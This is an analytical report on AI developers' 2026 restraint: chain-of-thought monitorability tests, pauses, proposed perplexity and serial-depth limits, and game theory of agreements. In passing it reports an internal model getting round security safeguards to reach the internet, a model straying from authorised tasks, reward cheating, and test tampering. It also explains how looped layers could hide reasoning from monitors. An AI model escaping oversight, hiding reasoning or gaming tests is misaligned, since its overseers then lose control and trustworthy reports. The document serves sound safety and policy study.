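The broadest request to developers came in a July 2025 position paper on chain-of-thought monitorability. Korbak and colleagues asked frontier developers to build tests of how monitorable a model's chain of thought is, publish the results in the model's system card (the safety document released with it), and weigh them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. The group included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but they wrote as individuals, so the paper did not commit their employers to anything.

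A developer considering an architecture without a readable chain of thought might ask whether to go ahead, and explain its decision in the system card if it released the model. If monitorability fell during training, the developer might return to an earlier saved copy of the model. Korbak and colleagues did not ask anyone to rule out a method, and they worried that a firm promise to protect the chain of thought in its current form could block better safety techniques.

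Developers and researchers have made the most progress on tests. David Lindner and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who both signed the paper, went on to help define opaque serial depth. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) provides a prompt that any capable language model can use to score whether a person can follow a chain of thought and whether it contains all the reasoning behind the answer. OpenAI published a test of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026).

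In November, OpenAI researchers including Pachocki looked for the causes of the decline in monitorability. They report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that better text prediction in pre-training and some architectural changes help a model reason without writing anything down. They conclude that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

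OpenAI has also published its results, including the unflattering ones for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although news of Astra's recurrent depth came from the press.

It is harder to tell whether test results have changed any decision. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI says it tracks signs of misalignment during reinforcement learning and uses them to help decide whether to continue or modify a training run. Yet the company released GPT-6.2 Astra after finding it harder to monitor than its predecessor in some tests. No developer has announced rejecting a model or architecture because its reasoning was too hard to read.

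OpenAI has shown some restraint in how it trains models. It hid o1-preview's chain of thought from customers, even though customers like to see a model's reasoning. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, Pachocki's main reason was that showing the reasoning would have put OpenAI under pressure to train it to look presentable, which could have made it less honest. A secondary reason was to stop rivals from copying it, so the decision also protected OpenAI's business.

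### What developers gave up in 2026

| Month | Decision | What it affected | How long it lasted | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its unconditional promise to pause | Future models | Open-ended | None |
| August | OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning | Training runs | Two weeks, and longer for the largest planned run | Delay, with no figure published |
| September | OpenAI pauses most work on its most capable models | Training, testing and use with tools | No end date announced, but GPT-6.2 was out by November | "Competitive cost", with no figure published |
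| September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | A release | Its successor came out in November | The planned October launch |
| September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Company oversight | Open-ended | None reported |
| November | Anthropic delays its next pre-training run | One model | At least six weeks | Six weeks or more of development time |

Anthropic and OpenAI both make their caution depend on what their competitors do. Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI already had a similar exception. Its 2025 safety framework allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without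 comparable safeguards, according to Rodriguez's *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026).

OpenAI did slow down in August. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it attributed this to its agents' attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. It restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Rodriguez calls the pause expensive and admirable. She adds that the outside testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

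The September pause came after an internal model got round security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI later said the pause had set it back against competitors, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

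In all these cases, OpenAI responded to a dangerous capability or a failure of control in a particular model, then kept training models in broadly the same way with more safeguards. It came closest to refusing a method when it reportedly limited Astra's loops to keep the chain of thought legible. That may have been a real sacrifice, or a few loops may have been the most profitable setting.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for restraint across the industry. His *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of progress between them and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September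 2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg cited Meta's own delay while implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

The Next Web reports that Pachocki, in *An Alien Mind* (6 September), wanted safety policies like OpenAI's and Anthropic's to become mandatory, with auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforcing them. In the White House accord of 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

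Anthropic's announcement of 30 November is the most informative, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. The company is delaying its next pre-training run from November to January, and it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on making later models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's voluntary wait is therefore roughly a sixth to a quarter of the one it says it would accept if every developer had to wait.

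The delay may not have hurt Anthropic much with investors. Parekh reports that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes makes a sacrifice to do the right thing, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced to act.

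The record shows that developers sometimes hold back despite competition. It is much weaker evidence about the invented case, where a developer would have to stay with method A for twelve months, at three times the price, while rivals used B. No pause in the table is known to have lasted more than about ten weeks.

### A limit on pre-training

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed a limit that would apply to every developer. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he published the company's log-perplexity scores, which measure how well its models predict text before any post-training. *Log-perplexity* is the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens in a text the model has not seen, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token. A lower score is better. For example, a model that gave the two tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 would score (0.69 + 1.39) / 2 = 1.04.

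On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, which correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40% for the right token. A later model scored about 0.76, or 47%, and began solving open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not go past it until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

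His reason is that he thinks AI could produce an "avalanche" of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring probably won't keep up, even though AI will help there too.

The limit could matter soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Some of the apparent acceleration may come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this, but notes that the philosopher Toby Ord is worried about it and that OpenAI's sample of code is small.

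Pachocki did not say where to set the limit or when it should begin. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that he did not define the milestone or say who would verify it. He conceded that companies use different test data, which makes their scores hard to compare, and that the measure misses gains made after pre-training.

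Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, concentrated on those later gains in his reply of 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also published Anthropic's own curve. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives figures from his comparison of OpenAI's models, using Anthropic's version of Epoch's Capabilities Index:

| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score |
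|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable, mostly because of outcome-based training. Kaplan therefore warned that limiting only pre-training could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where flawed rewards can teach a model to cheat. If he is right, the limit would favour the method that is probably harder to align. Consistent with this, Anthropic's automated misalignment scores fall as its pre-trained models get larger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2, although Kaplan cautions that models increasingly recognise such tests.

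He prefers a mix of measures, including capability tests after all training is finished, direct tests of whether models can escape monitoring, outside auditors based at AI companies, and a waiting period before those companies use a new model to build its successor.

Developers could also cheat on a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a very capable model could manage without the letter "Z". Suppose one token in a hundred contains a Z and a developer trains the model to give those tokens almost no probability, so that each scores 20. A model at 0.76 would then score about 0.95, which is worse than GPT-4's score, but it would lose little ability. Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would be good, but not as good as other proposals for slowing down.

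A perplexity limit also lets developers choose their method. If reaching the permitted score costs $100 million with method B and $300 million with method A, a developer that respects the limit still saves $200 million by choosing B.

### Limits on hidden reasoning

Some researchers would restrict hidden reasoning. The strictest proposal is never to give up monitorability for performance, a rule that Hashim reports some of Astra's critics favour. If the rule covered every step that weakens monitoring, it would also forbid a small loss of monitorability that led to a large gain in safety.

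A limit on serial depth, the number of layers a model can run in sequence between written tokens, would allow some loops. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, a harmful plan takes 1,000 layers of processing. A model limited to 100 layers between written tokens would have to write the plan down in about ten instalments, and a monitor could catch it. A developer could remove that protection by looping 100 layers ten times or by building 1,000 separate layers.

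For example, companies might set the limit at 17,000 steps, since no open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds that depth on Redwood's measure. At the 85 steps per layer from the earlier example, a model could run up to 200 layers for each token, so a 60-layer network could run through its layers three times (15,300 steps) but not four (20,400).

Another approach is to limit what a model can do without writing its reasoning down. According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), a developer would have to show two things before relying on monitoring: that the model cannot cause a catastrophe without its chain of thought, and that it still writes its reasoning readably when it needs one. If the reasoning were not readable, the developer might change the model's training or train another model to translate the reasoning into text.

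This approach measures the danger more directly than counting layers does, and it would catch hidden reasoning whatever design produced it. But the result depends on which tasks the testers try, and a developer gets it only after paying for the training run.

#### How outsiders could check

Anyone can download an open-weight model and count its layers, but checking a closed model requires access inside the company. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could do this if the companies let them examine both the design and the running system. They would need to see the running system because a developer can run a looped model with more loops than it used in training.

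Customers could run rougher checks. The arithmetic test that showed Astra's lead needed only ordinary access to the model, but Anthropic's systems blocked it, so companies would have to agree to allow such tests. Time per token is a poor guide because faster chips or a smaller network can hide the delay that loops add.

#### Objections

Companies treat architecture as a trade secret, so outsiders cannot check a claim like Pachocki's about Astra's depth. But an evaluator could confirm that a model is under the limit without publishing anything else about it, so secrecy hinders public checking more than it hinders an agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic have also been willing to release some sensitive numbers. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's perplexity scores gave competitors a clearer picture of its position, and Anthropic published its own curve 12 days later.

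Choosing the limit is harder. Nobody knows whether a dangerous plan takes 1,000 layers of processing or 100,000, and safety researchers' proposals differ by a factor of hundreds. Companies would also disagree for commercial reasons, because any limit close to current models would restrict some of them before others.

How much capability a developer gives up by complying depends on what the limit covers. In an Astral Codex Ten post, Claude Fable estimated the gain from doubling a model's layers, on a scale where 1 is a whole generation of progress, such as from GPT-4 to GPT-5. It estimated 0.03 for repeated layers and 0.25 for separate ones. These are an AI model's guesses and vary widely by task, but they suggest that developers would give up little under a ban on loops. They might give up about eight times as much under a depth limit that also stopped them adding ordinary layers.

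A developer that keeps a safer method could make up for part of the lost performance by using more computing power. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI has found a relatively small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model that writes less. The small model is easier to check but needs more computing power for every query, an added burden called an alignment tax. Kaplan would rather keep the stronger model and monitor it better. He accepts that it can do more reasoning that never appears in the text, but thinks monitoring models can still catch specific misconduct, such as tampering with tests, if they improve at the same rate.

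Some developers would stay outside any agreement. In *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the Hindustan Times asks whether rivals and makers of open-weight models would accept even a limit on perplexity. By Epoch's looser test, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If the leading companies held back for much longer than that, outsiders could overtake them with a method the leaders had agreed not to use.

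### When restraint is stable

Whether an agreement would last depends on whether each developer prefers to keep it when the others do. In what game theorists call a *prisoner's dilemma*, each developer gains by breaking the agreement whatever the others do, while in an *assurance game*, each prefers to keep it as long as the others do.

The table shows invented payoffs for a developer that can keep the readable method A or switch to the cheaper method B, while a rival has the same choice.

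| Game | The developer's choice | Rival holds | Rival switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Hold | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Switch | 4 | 1 |
| Assurance game | Hold | 4 | 0 |
| Assurance game | Switch | 3 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer earns one point more by switching, whether or not its rival holds. Both therefore switch and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by holding. Proof that the rival is holding does not help, because switching still earns more. The developers need a penalty for switching. If a fine, an angry regulator or lost customers took more than one point from a developer that switched alone, each would do better to hold as long as its rival held, and the game would become an assurance game.

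In the assurance game, a developer does best by making the same choice as its rival, whether that is holding or switching. A developer that thinks its rival will hold with probability *p* expects 4*p* from holding and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from switching, so it should hold if *p* is above one half. Inspections can be enough in this game because they raise *p*. With more rivals, the developer must be more confident in each one. If a switch by any one of four rivals would spoil the agreement, and the rivals decide independently, the developer must be at least 84% sure that each will hold.

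Developers also compete again with every new generation of models, so even in a prisoner's dilemma they may hold for fear that rivals will retaliate. Suppose that each round of releases matters 70% as much as the one before, and that once a rival discovers a switch, both use B from then on. A developer that always holds collects 10 points in total. One that switches collects 6.3 if the rival finds out after one round, 9.9 after three and 10.9 after four. Switching therefore pays off only if it stays secret for at least four rounds. If one round might decide the race, later rounds count for little and the threat of retaliation is weak.

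Developers' statements do not show which game they are in, because in both games every company wants its rivals to hold back and has reason to say that it will too. Business Standard reported that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called on 30 November for common standards so that companies that take longer over safety do not lose out to faster ones, which is consistent with either game. Anthropic has a 14-day wait and wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. This is better evidence that the company would accept more if others did, because it took on a small part of the burden first.

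There is also evidence that developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Rodriguez argues that each week of holding back lets rivals win customers, investors and researchers with a better model. OpenAI released Astra while its testers were still unsure that it was safe. Companies may also have different preferences. If Meta, or a Chinese open-weight developer, prefers to switch to the less safe method whatever the others do, the companies that would rather keep the safer one have less reason to.

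A law with penalties could hold such a company back, at least within one country. In a statement on AI policy, OpenAI has asked governments to set shared rules for when development should slow or stop, and Amodei wants his waiting period to be compulsory. President Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI development. But Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* reports that the Democrats' gains in the November midterm elections could renew efforts in Congress to pass safety rules.
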